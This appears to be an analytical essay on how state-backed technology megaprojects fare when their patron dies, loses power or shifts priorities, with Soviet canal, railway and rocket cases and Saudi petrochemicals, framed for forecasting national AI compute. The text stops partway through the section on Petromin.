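# What happens to state-directed technology megaprojects when the patron's attention or power shifts

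## Patrons, megaprojects and the ways support can shift

Governments often back technology and industrial projects that private investors find too large or too risky to start alone. In the twentieth century these included dams, space rockets, steelworks and national computer industries, and in the 2020s they include data centres for artificial intelligence. Many begin because of one ruler or ministry, the project's patron. Patrons die, lose office, run out of money or turn to something else, often years before the project is finished. Historians, economists and political scientists disagree about what then happens to the project.

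People who forecast which countries will hold the world's AI computing capacity also need to know what happens when a patron's attention or power shifts. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), most G20 countries had a budget line for national AI programmes by 2026, and a few large national programmes made up most of the disclosed investment. A forecaster who adds up announced data centres is also guessing how many of their backers will still be in place, and still interested, when payment is due.

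### Why the location of AI compute depends partly on states

Compute is the computing capacity that companies and laboratories use to train and run AI models. Analysts measure it in chips, usually converted to equivalents of Nvidia's H100, or in gigawatts (GW) of electric power drawn by data centres. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about European AI policy, puts China at about 11 percent of the world total in gigawatts but only about 5 percent in H100 equivalents, because Chinese chips do less work per watt.

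A country's compute share is the fraction of the world's AI compute that is inside its borders or that its companies and government control. The two measures can differ a great deal. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI also reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, including machines they run abroad.

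Most of this is corporate money. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which draws on 500 machines from 2019 to 2025, found that companies' share of total performance grew quickly while that of governments and universities shrank. States still have a large say in where companies build, mainly through permits and grid connections. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. An American site was worth roughly $10 billion. A one-year delay reduced that by $543 million, and a doubling of the electricity price reduced it by $441 million. The paper estimates that a project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Its baseline leaves out the 2026 war with Iran, which could slow construction in the Emirates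 considerably.

Governments also control who may buy the chips. Since January 2026, American officials have reviewed sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips case by case, under a rule that IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) analyses. A buyer whom Washington refuses has few alternatives, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

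Announced sites often depend on government support. Europe 2031 expects world capacity to grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to around 370 GW by 2031. Outside the United States, China and Europe, it lists announced gigawatt-scale projects totaling almost 24 GW, including 5 GW in the Emirates and 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia. It acknowledges that the multi-gigawatt projects on this list face higher execution risk. If the two Gulf states built none of theirs, the list's total would shrink by more than a third, but world capacity would be only about 2 percent lower and the American lead would hardly change.

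### Megaproject, patron and personalist rule

A megaproject costs at least about a billion dollars, or the equivalent for the economy concerned, and takes years to build. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) uses the same threshold and adds that megaprojects aim to change the structure of a society, while ordinary projects fit into it. The threshold is lower for smaller economies because a less expensive project can still be a very large undertaking for them, as was the airport that Sierra Leone priced at $318 million in 2016.

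A patron is the person or body whose backing gives a project its budget, priority and protection. Priority determines which project gets engineers, cement or electricity when these are scarce. Protection keeps auditors, lenders and rival ministries from stopping the work. A patron can withdraw any one of these and leave the others in place, which is partly why outsiders find it hard to see when support has ended. One reason politicians become patrons is the rapture that Flyvbjerg says they get from building monuments to themselves and their causes.

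Personalist rule is government in which one leader, rather than a party, army or set of offices, controls appointments and policy. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, define it slightly more broadly to include rule by a small elite. They contrast Mobutu's Zaire and Saddam Hussein's Iraq with Mexico under its long-ruling party and with Singapore. They also collect reasons to expect worse decisions from personalist rulers: subordinates who fear reprisal keep bad news to themselves, and the ruler may prefer loyal subordinates to competent ones. If that is right, a personalist patron would probably back a failing project for longer than a better-informed one would, and then perhaps drop it abruptly. Patronage does not require personalist rule, though, since elected presidents and ministries also have pet projects.

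### Three shocks

Support can fail in three ways. In a loss of power, the patron dies, leaves office or falls to rivals. In a shift of attention, the patron stays in power but puts something else first. In a loss of means, the patron still wants the project but can no longer pay for it. Corporate projects face much the same hazards. *Project termination* (Sohmen, 2002) lists among the causes of trouble a champion who loses power in a shake-out, a parent company that loses interest after a change of strategy, and a lack of money.

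A patron's loss of power is usually easier to date than a shift in attention, because leaders rarely announce that they have lost interest. Evidence of a shift has to come from budgets, visits and appointments. It is also hard to tell whether a patron has lost interest or run short of money. A rough check is to compare the project with the patron's others. If they all shrink together, the patron has run short of money. If one shrinks while a newer one grows, the patron's priorities have changed. Most cases involve some of both, because a ruler with less money has to decide which projects matter most.

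The shocks also tend to arrive together, and one can cause another. A fall in export prices can empty the treasury and force the ruler from office in the same year. Flyvbjerg reports that each year of delay in a large construction project is associated with about 4.6 percent in extra cost, which would be $1.2 billion for London's $26 billion Crossrail line. A patron who lets the work slow down may therefore be unable to afford to speed it up later.

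The Mamamah airport in Sierra Leone shows why a case proves little until one knows the order of events. Bonacina and Gazibo (2023), in *The Belt and Road Initiative and the Fate of Presidential Mega Infrastructures*, trace how President Ernest Bai Koroma's government first negotiated the airport with China in 2011 and postponed it when commodity prices fell. The Ebola epidemic delayed it again. China's export-import bank approved a loan, but in 2016 the International Monetary Fund's doubts about the airport's viability delayed the final agreement. Work began in March 2018, days before an election, and the opposition candidate who won cancelled the project within months.

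The money ran short years before the last two events, and the patron kept the project alive despite the shortage, so both the shortage and the election could have caused it to stop. The last two events alone would suggest that the project fell with its patron. Bonacina and Gazibo favour the political explanation, but they chose two projects that had both stopped, and they propose comparing them with African projects that went ahead.

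### Five outcomes

Sohmen repeats a textbook list of four ways a project can end: extinction, addition to the parent organisation as a separate unit, integration into its existing departments, and starvation. He adds suspension. Extinction covers both successes and failures, such as a finished school building and a drug that fails its tests, so it is an awkward category for judging the effect of a patron's departure. The following five outcomes keep the useful distinctions.

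- Continued. The same organisation works towards the same purpose with enough money to make progress. A project that its builders finish and then run as planned belongs here too.
- Absorbed. Another body takes over the staff, assets and budget, and the purpose stays the same. To tell this from continuation, look at who employs the engineers.
- Redirected. The purpose changes. The test is whether the original target, such as a payload, an output or a set of users, still governs what the staff build. A project that changes both owner and purpose counts as redirected.
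- Starved. The project still exists in law but gets too little money to advance towards any purpose, old or new. It may go on paying guards and a few salaries for years.
- Cancelled. Someone with the authority to end the project has formally done so. If money returned tomorrow and the managers could resume under the existing decisions, the project was only starved. If they would need a new decision to begin, it was cancelled.

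Officials most often have reason to obscure the last distinction, since starving a project is less embarrassing than cancelling it. Tanzania's planned port at Bagamoyo, the home town of President Jakaya Kikwete, is an example. Kikwete's successor, John Magufuli, came from the same party. In January 2016 his government put the port on hold for six months of study. That June it kept the port in its five-year plan, and late in 2017 a minister was still promising that the port would open by 2021. There was still no construction in 2018, and in 2019 Magufuli suspended the project indefinitely. Bagamoyo was starved throughout, and the 2019 suspension came close to cancellation, whereas Mamamah was plainly cancelled. Outcomes also need dates, because an observer in 2017 who relied on official statements would have classed Bagamoyo as continued.

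### The cases

The table gives the patron and the shock for each project, with shocks in order of time where there was more than one.

| Project | Patron | Shock | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet construction: late Stalin-era canals and railways | Joseph Stalin | Loss of power (death) | 1953 |
| Soviet rocketry: Vladimir Chelomei's design bureau | Nikita Khrushchev | Loss of power (removal) | 1964 |
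| Soviet computing: the plan for a national network | Premier Alexei Kosygin, in part | Disputed: weak backing or rival ministries | 1970 |
| Gulf petrochemicals: Saudi Basic Industries Corporation | Fahd, as crown prince and then king | Loss of means (oil prices); loss of power (stroke, then death) | 1986; 1995 and 2005 |
| Japan's Fifth Generation computer project | Ministry of International Trade and Industry | No leader to lose; planned term ended | 1992 |
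| Indonesia's aircraft industry | President Suharto, through his minister B. J. Habibie | Loss of means; loss of power (resignation) | 1997–98; May 1998 |
| Malaysia's Multimedia Super Corridor | Mahathir Mohamad | Loss of power (retirement) | 2003 |
| South Korea's heavy industry drive | Park Chung Hee | Shift of attention (to inflation); loss of power (assassination) | April 1979; October 1979 |
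| Saudi Arabia's NEOM | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman | Shift of attention, with tighter money | From 2024 |

Japan's project differs from the others in that it was small for an economy of Japan's size, costing a few hundred million dollars over its life, and its patron was a ministry. A ministry can change its priorities or lose its budget, but it can't die as a leader can. This makes the project a useful comparison, because if it ended in much the same way as projects with a personal patron, then losing a leader cannot be necessary for that kind of ending.

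### Three views of what decides

One view is that a project depends on its patron, because a ruler builds what suits him and his supporters, and a successor with different supporters has little reason to keep funding it. *White Elephants* (Robinson and Torvik, 2017) models this formally. In the model, a white elephant (a project that costs society more than it yields) wins votes precisely because only the politician who built it would keep it running.

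A rival view holds that a project's fate depends mainly on the organisation that runs it. A state body may outlast its founder if its own budget, its own staff rules and direct access to the ruler insulate it from ordinary ministries and patronage appointments. Hertog (2010), in *Defying the resource curse*, argues that several Gulf state companies succeeded because their countries had no history of populist mobilisation and their regimes had a free hand in economic policy.

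Others think that money and technology determine whether a project survives, and that leaders matter much less than they appear to. In this view, projects end because they have no customers, a rival technology does the job more cheaply or the state runs out of money, and a change of ruler mostly determines when they end.

These views differ on whether a change of leader matters in itself. If a ruler died while the budget and technology stayed the same, those who stress the patron would expect the project to fail, those who stress money would expect it to continue, and those who stress organisation would first ask who runs it. Cases where only the ruler changes are rare, so the discussion below pays close attention to the order in which shocks occur.

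They also differ on sunk costs, meaning money already spent that nobody can recover. Suppose a steelworks costs 10 billion in all, the state has spent 7 billion, and the finished plant would be worth 4 billion. Starting it was a mistake, but spending the remaining 3 billion now buys a plant worth 4 billion, so even a successor who despised the founder should finish it. This logic protects a project only late in construction, and only if the plant would be worth running. In Robinson and Torvik's model, the construction money has already been spent when the rival takes office, and he closes the white elephant anyway.

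People also finish projects for worse reasons. In experiments, they keep putting money into failing projects because of what they have already spent, and Flyvbjerg describes an early overcommitment to one concept that hardens as the project goes on. A patron's successors may well feel this pull too, since experiments give only moderate support to the idea that personal involvement strengthens it. If only the person who made the original choice felt it, sunk costs would stop protecting a project once its patron left.

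Finally, they tend to count survival differently. Someone who studies patrons looks for the named project, with its original purpose and its place in the budget. Someone who studies organisations looks for the company or agency, and may count it as a survivor even if it has dropped the product it was founded to make. An economist may care only whether the factories and skills were later put to productive use, under any owner. They can therefore agree on the facts of a case and still reach opposite conclusions. A forecaster of compute has to count the gigawatts that run, and by that measure a data centre that another body absorbs is equal to one that continues as before.

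## The view that projects fall with their patrons

### What a successor gains by stopping the work

Suppose a patron dies in the third year of a ten-year project. A successor who continues it pays for the other seven years, and people will probably still credit his predecessor. If he cancels it, he can spend the money on something of his own. He usually needs the money, too, because most of a state's budget goes to wages, pensions and the army, and people notice at once if those are cut. Few people outside the building trades will miss a half-built canal, because nobody uses it yet.

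A successor may also want to cancel the project publicly, to show officials and the population that things have changed. The best time to do this is immediately, while people still blame the waste on his late predecessor. If he waits three years, they will blame him. If this reasoning is right, cancellations should cluster in the first months after a succession.

A new ruler also hears things that the old one didn't. An engineer who thinks a canal is pointless may tell only colleagues, in memos that never leave the ministry. Once the old ruler is gone, objecting is safe and may even help the engineer's career. A successor who finally gets honest advice will mostly cancel bad projects, while one who wants only credit and money will cancel good projects as readily as bad ones.

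The argument is weakest on credit. If the patron of a ten-year project dies in year nine, the successor pays for only one year and can take credit at the opening. So the argument applies mainly to projects in their early and middle years.

Robinson and Torvik add a reason why a ruler would leave his successor a bad project. In their model, two politicians from different regions compete in an election. The incumbent can build a plant in his own region before the election, and the winner decides whether to run it. Neither politician can credibly promise voters cash, because the winner would rather keep it. A wasteful plant wins the incumbent votes because only he would keep it running, whereas either politician would run an efficient plant for its revenue.

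Suppose the plant costs 5 to build, and running it costs the treasury 1 and gives the region 3, so the country loses 3 overall. The incumbent values his region's income at half the value of his own, so running the plant gains him 1.5 and costs him 1, and he keeps it open. The rival places no value on that region's income, so he closes the plant to save 1. But once the 5 has been spent, the country is 2 better off with the plant open, so a successor can be wrong to close a project even if it should not have been built.

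Robinson and Torvik cite road spending in Kenya as evidence. President Kenyatta's home provinces and those of his successor, Daniel arap Moi, each had a third of the population. Within a year of Moi's accession, the share of spending going to Kenyatta's provinces fell from 44 to 28 percent, and by 1986 it was 16 percent, against 67 percent for Moi's. Robinson and Torvik also cite an official in the Dominican Republic who said that one government had paralysed hundreds of projects begun by an earlier one. This is weaker evidence than the Kenyan figures because the official was describing a rival's record. But the Kenyan figures show where new money went, and a government can redirect new spending without abandoning half-built roads.

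The model also depends on voters. Soviet voters could not remove a leader, so any explanation there has to rely on the other motives. The Soviet Union had two abrupt successions within twelve years, and both left large projects without their patron.

### Stalin's building programme, March 1953

Joseph Stalin died on 5 March 1953. The Soviet Ministry of Internal Affairs (MVD) ran the labour camps and was the largest construction ministry, with about 9 percent of all state capital investment in 1952. Prisoners dug its canals and laid its railways. Lavrenty Beria, a senior member of Stalin's circle, took over the ministry when Stalin died. On 17 March he sent a memorandum on its enterprises to Georgy Malenkov, the new head of government, and the next day the government moved the MVD's factories and building sites to the economic ministries. On 21 March Beria sent the government a draft decree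 to stop 20 projects.

Vorobyeva (2020) sorts the projects into three groups in *Трансформация лагерной системы МВД под влиянием Проекта Постановления Совета Министров СССР*, a Russian conference paper on how the decree changed the camps. The waterworks included the Main Turkmen Canal across the Karakum desert and a canal from the Volga to the Ural. The railways and roads included a line along the Arctic Circle from Salekhard to Igarka and a tunnel to the island of Sakhalin. The third group was four industrial plants, two of them for synthetic fuel. The 20 projects were estimated to cost 31.2 billion roubles in total, and the 1953 plan gave them 3.3 billion. Builders had already spent 5.9 billion on 15 of them and had not started the other five. The MVD had not yet assigned anyone to run three of the 20.

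At the 1953 rate, spending the remaining 25.3 billion roubles would have taken almost eight years. Most of the programme was therefore still at the planning stage, when a successor has most to gain by stopping it.

The exception was the Salekhard–Igarka railway. Vorobyeva puts spending on it at about 3.8 billion roubles, more than half its estimated cost and nearly two thirds of everything spent on the whole list. The other 14 projects under way had used about 2.1 billion, less than a tenth of what they and the five unstarted ones would have cost, so stopping them was cheap. Beria wrote off the 3.8 billion spent on the railway even though finishing it was expected to cost less than that.

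Khlevnyuk gives different figures in *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953*, with 3.3 billion roubles for the railway and 49 billion for the estimated cost of all the projects the ministry proposed to shut. He and Vorobyeva both cite the same published collection of camp documents, so neither is an independent check on the other. The 49 billion may cover a longer list than the 20 projects. Even at the lower railway figure, the line accounts for more than half of what the builders had spent.

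Beria made no allowance for the money already spent on the railway. His letter to the government stressed the metal, equipment and labour that the projects would still use, which are the relevant costs once sunk costs are ignored. Finishing the line made sense only if a working Arctic railway was worth more than the remaining cost, and he judged that the economy had no urgent need of it. Such doubts had a precedent in the White Sea–Baltic Canal, which prisoners finished in 1933. According to Khlevnyuk, ships used only 44 percent of its capacity in 1940 and 20 percent in 1950.

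Spending half the budget may not have built half the railway, either. Khlevnyuk notes that the MVD funded many projects without designs or estimates, covering whatever the builders spent, and that both prisoners and their bosses padded the figures for work done. A successor who inspects the site may find much less built than the accounts suggest.

None of this proves that Stalin's death was the cause. The ministry was badly overcommitted. Its projects had an estimated cost of 105 billion roubles, and the 1953 plan allotted about 13 billion, so finishing them would have taken about eight years at that rate, even with no new projects. Khlevnyuk concludes that the only way out was to scrap some of them. Stalin's government had halted projects before. By 1938 it had suspended work on some 5,000 kilometres of railway, more than the whole network gained between 1933 and 1939, and in September 1940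 it froze the Kuibyshev dam on the Volga after three years' work, for lack of labour.

A shortage of money and labour could stop a Soviet project while its patron was alive and well. But the shortage was as severe in February 1953 as in March, and the draft five-year plan for 1951–55 would have raised the MVD's investment more than two and a half times. The budget stayed the same in those weeks, but the person who could approve a cut changed. Lack of money probably explains why some projects had to be cancelled, and Stalin's death explains why so many were cancelled in one month. Vorobyeva finds no earlier Soviet cut of comparable size except at the start of the war with Germany.

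### A reform that was waiting

The speed of the change suggests that officials had thought about it beforehand, and there is direct evidence that they had considered releasing prisoners. Beria proposed an amnesty on 26 March, and newspapers printed the decree the next day. Over the following three months about 1.5 million people, or about 60 percent of all prisoners, left the camps and prisons. In *The End of the Gulag*, Tikhonov argues that nobody could have planned this in three weeks, and he finds the plan in the ministry's files.

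In June 1951 Stepan Mamulov, a deputy minister from Beria's circle, proposed moving 1.8 million prisoners out of the camps and into exile in remote regions, where they would work on MVD projects for wages. The state would save 8 billion roubles a year on their upkeep. The head of the camp administration, Ivan Dolgikh, objected that this would require reorganising every site that used prisoners and would seriously damage the economy. It would also require revising the penal code. The ministry's leadership rejected the idea.

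Tikhonov compares the mix of offences in Mamulov's list with the mix among the people freed by the 1953 amnesty. Thieves of public property made up 35 percent of the list and 33 percent of those freed, and thieves of personal property made up 24 percent of both. No category differs by more than two percentage points. Tikhonov infers that Beria's amnesty followed Mamulov's plan, and that Stalin's death gave the ministry an excuse for a reform it already wanted.

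The match is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because any scheme that released the less dangerous prisoners would draw on the same camp population and so produce a similar mix. Mamulov also meant to keep these people at work on the ministry's building sites, whereas the amnesty let them go. The files do establish that, almost two years before Stalin died, a senior official had worked out in detail how to empty most of the camps. They also show that the objections to the camps had not reached the top as a formal proposal. Tikhonov remarks that only the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, could have launched an amnesty, and that Stalin's death protected the ministry's leaders from the charge of tampering with criminal law.

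This fits the argument about silent officials quite well but the argument about credit badly. The man who stopped the projects headed the ministry that was building them, unlike the outsider in Robinson and Torvik's model, who punishes a rival's supporters. By giving up the building sites, he also gave up a great deal of staff and budget, which bureaucrats are thought to avoid.

The cancellations outlasted Beria. His colleagues arrested him in June and had him shot in December, and Khrushchev accused him of freeing criminals in order to seize power. Even so, they did not restart the Arctic railway or the Turkmen canal. A cancelled project stays cancelled without further decisions, so a cancellation can outlast its author in a way that a half-built project can't. Some of the cancelled projects were later revived on their merits. The Volga–Baltic waterway was on Beria's list, and ships began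 using the rebuilt route in 1964.

### How much of the programme fell

Historians focus on the 20 projects that were stopped, which makes the collapse look more complete than it was. Those projects made up 30 percent of the MVD's programme by estimated cost, or 47 percent on Khlevnyuk's larger figure. They made up about a quarter of planned spending, since the 1953 plan fell from 13.3 billion roubles to about 10 billion. Most of the other projects moved to other ministries and continued, which counts as absorption. Most of the programme, by value, therefore survived the death of Stalin, the most powerful patron in Soviet history.

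CIA analysts tried to work out from newspapers what was happening to the big Soviet construction projects. *Soviet Press Coverage of Great Construction Projects During Three Periods* (1953) compares the space, in inches, that four Soviet papers gave the projects in the second quarter of 1952 and a year later. Coverage of the Main Turkmen Canal fell from 1,085 inches to none, while coverage of the Kuibyshev dam, which Stalin had revived in 1950, rose from 172 inches to 222.

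The analysts did not know about Beria's decree, but they guessed correctly that the canal was in trouble. They thought the dam had kept its coverage because it was closest to completion. They also drew on an article in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, in which the head of the canal works wrote that he would need over a million tons of steel and over two million tons of cement, more cement than all the plants in Central Asia could supply.

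The count is less useful as a general measure of attention. Space for every project except Kuibyshev fell sharply, yet the government went on to finish several of the others, so only a fall to zero distinguished an abandoned project from one receiving less coverage. The CIA analysts suggested that editors wanted room for consumer goods, and that surveys and expeditions had given them more to print in 1952.

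### Khrushchev's rocket designer, October 1964

Vladimir Chelomei designed missiles and spacecraft at a bureau called OKB-52. Nikita Khrushchev let him into the field in 1960, partly to give Sergei Korolev, the designer behind Sputnik, a competitor. Khrushchev's son worked for Chelomei. According to *The Missile Design Bureaux and Soviet Manned Space Policy* (Barry, 1996), Khrushchev personally ordered officials to move resources to Chelomei over the resistance of Dmitry Ustinov, who had built up the bureaus of Korolev and of a third designer, Mikhail Yangel.

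On 14 October 1964 the party leadership removed Khrushchev. His successors condemned his "hare-brained schemes" and promised collective leadership and respect for experts. Leonid Brezhnev, the new party leader, had worked closely with Korolev and had political roots in Dnepropetrovsk, where Yangel had his bureau. Chelomei had lost his patron, and Khrushchev's other protégés suffered as well, including the founders of a new microelectronics centre. But Chelomei's three big projects ended in three different ways, which complicates the view that projects fall with their patrons.

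Khrushchev approved Chelomei's UR-200 intercontinental missile in 1961 alongside Yangel's very similar R-36, on the understanding that only one would go into mass production. The UR-200's first two test flights, in November 1963 and April 1964, failed. On 24 September 1964 Khrushchev watched both missiles fly. According to RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of Soviet rocketry, he then chose the R-36. Chelomei's team launched two leftover UR-200s on 2 and 20 October. After the second launch, Chelomei telephoned Alexei Kosygin, the new premier, to report a success and try to save the project. Kosygin told him to report to his minister.

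On this account Khrushchev himself cancelled the UR-200, three weeks before he fell. RussianSpaceWeb's *Birth of Proton* instead places the cancellation after the coup and hints that Brezhnev's ties to Dnepropetrovsk played a part. The earlier date is more convincing, because it is tied to a specific occasion and because Khrushchev's son, who had every reason to blame his father's enemies, wrote in his memoirs that he never understood why his father preferred the R-36. (The factory that built the UR-200 later gave a reason: the missile could not stay fuelled for long.) Perhaps the paperwork came after the coup, which would reconcile the two accounts. Either way, the UR-200 is poor evidence that projects fall with their patrons. Chelomei did lose access in October, because under Kosygin he could no longer go over his minister's head with a telephone call, as he could under Khrushchev.

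The LK-1 was a capsule meant to carry one cosmonaut around the Moon without landing. The government approved it on 3 August 1964, ten weeks before the coup against Khrushchev, and left Korolev out of that mission. The plan allowed for 12 uncrewed flights and up to 10 crewed ones, at a cost of 380 million roubles, with the first cosmonaut to fly by mid-1967. The craft existed only on paper when Khrushchev fell.

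The new leaders did not cancel it at once. They ordered a review of everything at Chelomei's bureau by a commission that met in August 1965 under Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences and an old ally of Chelomei's. According to Zak's *Chelomei's first foray to the Moon*, the commission recommended speeding the project up, and only Korolev's three men dissented. A week later Leonid Smirnov, the official in charge of the arms industry, complained that the bureau "was still drawing pictures".

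Inspectors went to both bureaus in early September. Chelomei's deputies showed them wooden models, according to NASA's history *Challenge to Apollo*, while Korolev's engineers had at least ten metal models of the Soyuz spacecraft on the factory floor. Some of this account comes from Korolev's deputy Vasily Mishin, who was not neutral. On 25 October 1965, a year after the coup, the government told Chelomei to stop work on the LK-1 and gave the mission to a stripped-down Soyuz.

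Khrushchev's fall mattered because it let Chelomei's rival back into a mission from which Khrushchev's government had excluded him. The delay also mattered, and Chelomei would probably have been just as late with Khrushchev in office. It is unclear whether Khrushchev would have tolerated the delay, though his choice of the R-36 suggests that his patience had limits. The replacement also failed, and no Soviet cosmonaut ever flew around the Moon. Americans did so in December 1968. Chelomei's engineers reused part of the LK-1 design in a later spacecraft for his military space stations.

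In 1962 Chelomei persuaded Khrushchev to back the UR-500 rocket, now called Proton, as both a carrier for an enormous nuclear bomb and a space launcher. By 1964 its military use was already in doubt. That September, Khrushchev reportedly looked at a model of its underground silo and asked whether the country was going to build communism or silos for the UR-500. RussianSpaceWeb gives two dates for the end of the missile version, August 1964 in its chronology and August 1965 in its narrative. If the earlier date is right, Khrushchev's own government made this decision too.

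Proton first flew on 16 July 1965 and put a 12-tonne scientific satellite into orbit, but it was still nearly cancelled. Chelomei's people later said that around August one of them had seen a draft decree cancelling it, prepared by Korolev and already signed by Smirnov, Ustinov and the new minister for rocketry. Keldysh argued that the rocket could send cosmonauts around the Moon before the Americans, and it was kept for that purpose. Only Chelomei's side has reported the signed draft. By 26 August Smirnov wanted the rocket at the centre of the crewed programme, so if the story is true, he changed his mind within weeks. Proton went on flying for more than half a century.

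### What the survivors had

The same two successions left behind projects that died and projects that did well, so it is possible to compare them.

| Project | State when the patron fell | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Main Turkmen Canal | Surveys and early works | Cancelled, 1953 |
| Salekhard–Igarka railway | Over half the budget spent | Cancelled, 1953 |
| Kuibyshev dam | Well under way | Absorbed by another ministry; first power in 1955 |
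| Karakum Canal | Design approved, very little money | Continued; first 400 km open in 1959 |
| UR-200 missile | In flight tests, already rejected | Cancelled, 1964 |
| LK-1 lunar craft | Drawings | Cancelled, 1965 |
| UR-500 (Proton) | Built, first flight nine months away | Redirected from missile to space launcher |

Stalin's Volga dams at Kuibyshev and Stalingrad are the obvious counterexamples to this view. Both supplied electricity under Khrushchev, although official propaganda had counted them, like the Turkmen canal, among Stalin's own "construction projects of communism". Kuibyshev may have survived because it was nearly finished when Stalin died, but Stalingrad produced no power until the end of 1958, more than five years later.

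The amount already spent also doesn't distinguish the projects that continued from those that were abandoned. The railway was abandoned after using more than half its budget, while the Karakum Canal continued after using almost none of its own.

The two canals make the most useful comparison, because both were to carry water from the Amu Darya across Turkmenistan. *戦後スターリン期トルクメニスタンにおける運河建設計画とアラル海問題* (Chida 2009), a Japanese study of these plans, traces both through the Soviet archives. Moscow approved the Karakum Canal in 1947 but gave it very little money, 7 million roubles that year and a planned 4 million for 1949. Turkmenistan's leaders kept asking for more. In September 1950 Moscow announced the Main Turkmen Canal, a far more ambitious scheme that would run 1,100 kilometres through the desert and cover the land with farms, pasture and trees. The Karakum Canal then received little attention,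 although engineers went on with the design.

In the spring of 1953, after Stalin's death, the Soviet government cancelled the Main Turkmen Canal but kept the smaller Karakum Canal. Its builders reached the Murghab river in 1959, the Tejen in 1960 and the capital, Ashgabat, in 1962. Stalin's government had approved both canals, so his patronage can't explain why only one survived. If anything, his enthusiasm for the larger canal had been taking resources from the Karakum Canal, which benefited from his death.

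Chida's account suggests two things that it had and its rival lacked. Farmers on the Murghab and the Tejen already needed the water, after three years of severe drought from 1946, and the republic's government spoke for them in Moscow before and after Stalin. The route also came in stages. Each stretch reached a river valley that could use it, so a minister could approve 400 kilometres, see cotton growing, and then decide about the next 138. The desert canal needed far more steel and cement before it would repay anyone. (Surviving was not the same as being a good idea. The Aral Sea began to shrink once the Karakum Canal started to take its water.)

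Chelomei's LK-1 capsule and UR-500 rocket make an even closer comparison, because they had lost the same patron and faced the same enemies, and Keldysh defended both in the same month. The UR-500 had already flown, while the LK-1 was still on paper. Smirnov and his colleagues could replace the capsule with Korolev's, which was further along, but they had no other rocket that could send a crew around the Moon by the fiftieth anniversary of the Revolution in November 1967, since Korolev's own large rocket would not be ready. Keldysh's support was evidently not enough to save the LK-1, though without it the UR-500 might have been cancelled too.

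So the projects that survived had a use that the new leaders also wanted, and no rival could serve it sooner. This was also true of the Volga dams, since every industrial ministry needed electricity whoever was in power. The railway to Igarka had cost far more than the UR-500, but nobody in the new government seems to have needed it.

The claim that projects survive because they are useful risks being circular when the best evidence of a project's usefulness is that people kept it. The cases only partly avoid this problem. The drought on the Murghab and the flight of July 1965 came before the decisions they help to explain, but the judgement that the Arctic railway met no urgent need comes from the man who closed it. Seven projects from two successions in one country can't settle how often a patron's fall is fatal to a project. The statistical studies discussed later address that question.

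These cases show how long the danger can last. Beria needed sixteen days, and the LK-1 lasted another year. Chelomei's bureau survived for more than a decade while an enemy, Ustinov, oversaw defence and space from the party secretariat. Barry notes that Ustinov dismantled it in 1976, as soon as he could. Until then he could not overrule the more senior members of the leadership. Khrushchev's successors had agreed that no one man should again decide such things alone, and that agreement also protected Chelomei, Khrushchev's favourite designer.

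## The view that well-protected organisations outlive patrons: Gulf petrochemicals

Chelomei's bureau survived twelve extra years because of a stand-off among his superiors that nobody had arranged to protect him. Some scholars think a ruler can provide such protection on purpose. Their usual example is the Saudi Basic Industries Corporation (SABIC), which the Saudi government founded in 1976 to make petrochemicals and other basic industrial goods. King Fahd, its main sponsor, died in 2005, and SABIC is still operating in late 2026.

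### Why a ruler might leave a firm alone

The Gulf monarchies own several profitable state firms, although economists tend to expect state firms to be inefficient, and those in oil states even more so, because the treasury can cover almost any loss. Hertog's 2010 article attributes these firms' success to two conditions.

A state firm usually loses money because politicians make it hire people who need jobs, sell its goods cheaply or buy from their friends. Good Authority's *Can there be good Middle Eastern state-owned enterprises?* (2015) contrasts the Gulf dynasties, which held power long before oil, with the military regimes of Egypt, Syria and Libya. The officers had no inherited claim to rule, so they won obedience by providing secure jobs and subsidised goods through state factories. The Gulf rulers have no such populist past, so they have less reason to fill a chemical plant with surplus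 workers.

Hertog's other condition is that the regime has a free hand in economic policy. Without it, a parliament, a union or a strong merchant lobby can force jobs and contracts out of a state firm against the ruler's wishes, even if he doesn't need to give favours. Kuwait's ruling family, for example, is as old as its neighbours', but Hertog (2008), in *Petromin*, a history of the Saudi state oil agency of that name, classes the Kuwaiti oil company as politicised because populist groups gained a stake in it.

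Where both conditions hold, a ruler can shield a firm, but he also has to want to. The same history sorts oil exporters' national companies by how the state acquired its oil industry. Where governments seized it in a fight with foreign companies, as in Iran, Mexico and Algeria, all the resulting firms became politicised. Indonesia and Nigeria avoided an all-out fight, but their companies became politicised anyway because small elites enriched themselves.

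Hertog set out to explain these firms' profits, not their survival. To show that they outlive their patrons, the argument also needs the point that a successor has little to gain by closing a profitable firm.

Saudi rulers did, however, use public jobs on an enormous scale to win support. Hertog's *The political economy of reforms under Vision 2030* traces this to the late 1950s and 1960s, when Faisal, then prime minister, adopted many of the nationalist opposition's economic demands to weaken it. By 2019, public salaries made up 504 billion of the state's 1,048 billion riyals of spending. Most of the jobs were in ministries and the security forces, which probably made it easier for SABIC to hire only the people it needed. If so, SABIC's protection depended partly on the state having enough oil income to employ citizens elsewhere.

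### A king's death in a boom

Petromin came before SABIC. A royal decree created it in November 1962 to run the oil and mineral business outside the territory of Aramco, the American-owned company that produced Saudi oil. Its governor, Abdulhadi Taher, answered to the oil minister, Ahmad Zaki Yamani, whose patron was Faisal, king from 1964. Two of Faisal's sons held senior posts at Petromin. It was a state agency with no capital of its own, and the government approved its operating budget.

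Taher tried to pursue many projects at once, including refineries, steel and glass works, mines and fertiliser plants. By 1970 Petromin had more than 3,000 employees but had achieved little. A fertiliser venture with the American company Occidental ended in arbitration, and a petrochemical venture with Phillips made no progress. In January 1975 the board approved a $13 billion programme for the next five years, which included up to seven petrochemical plants.

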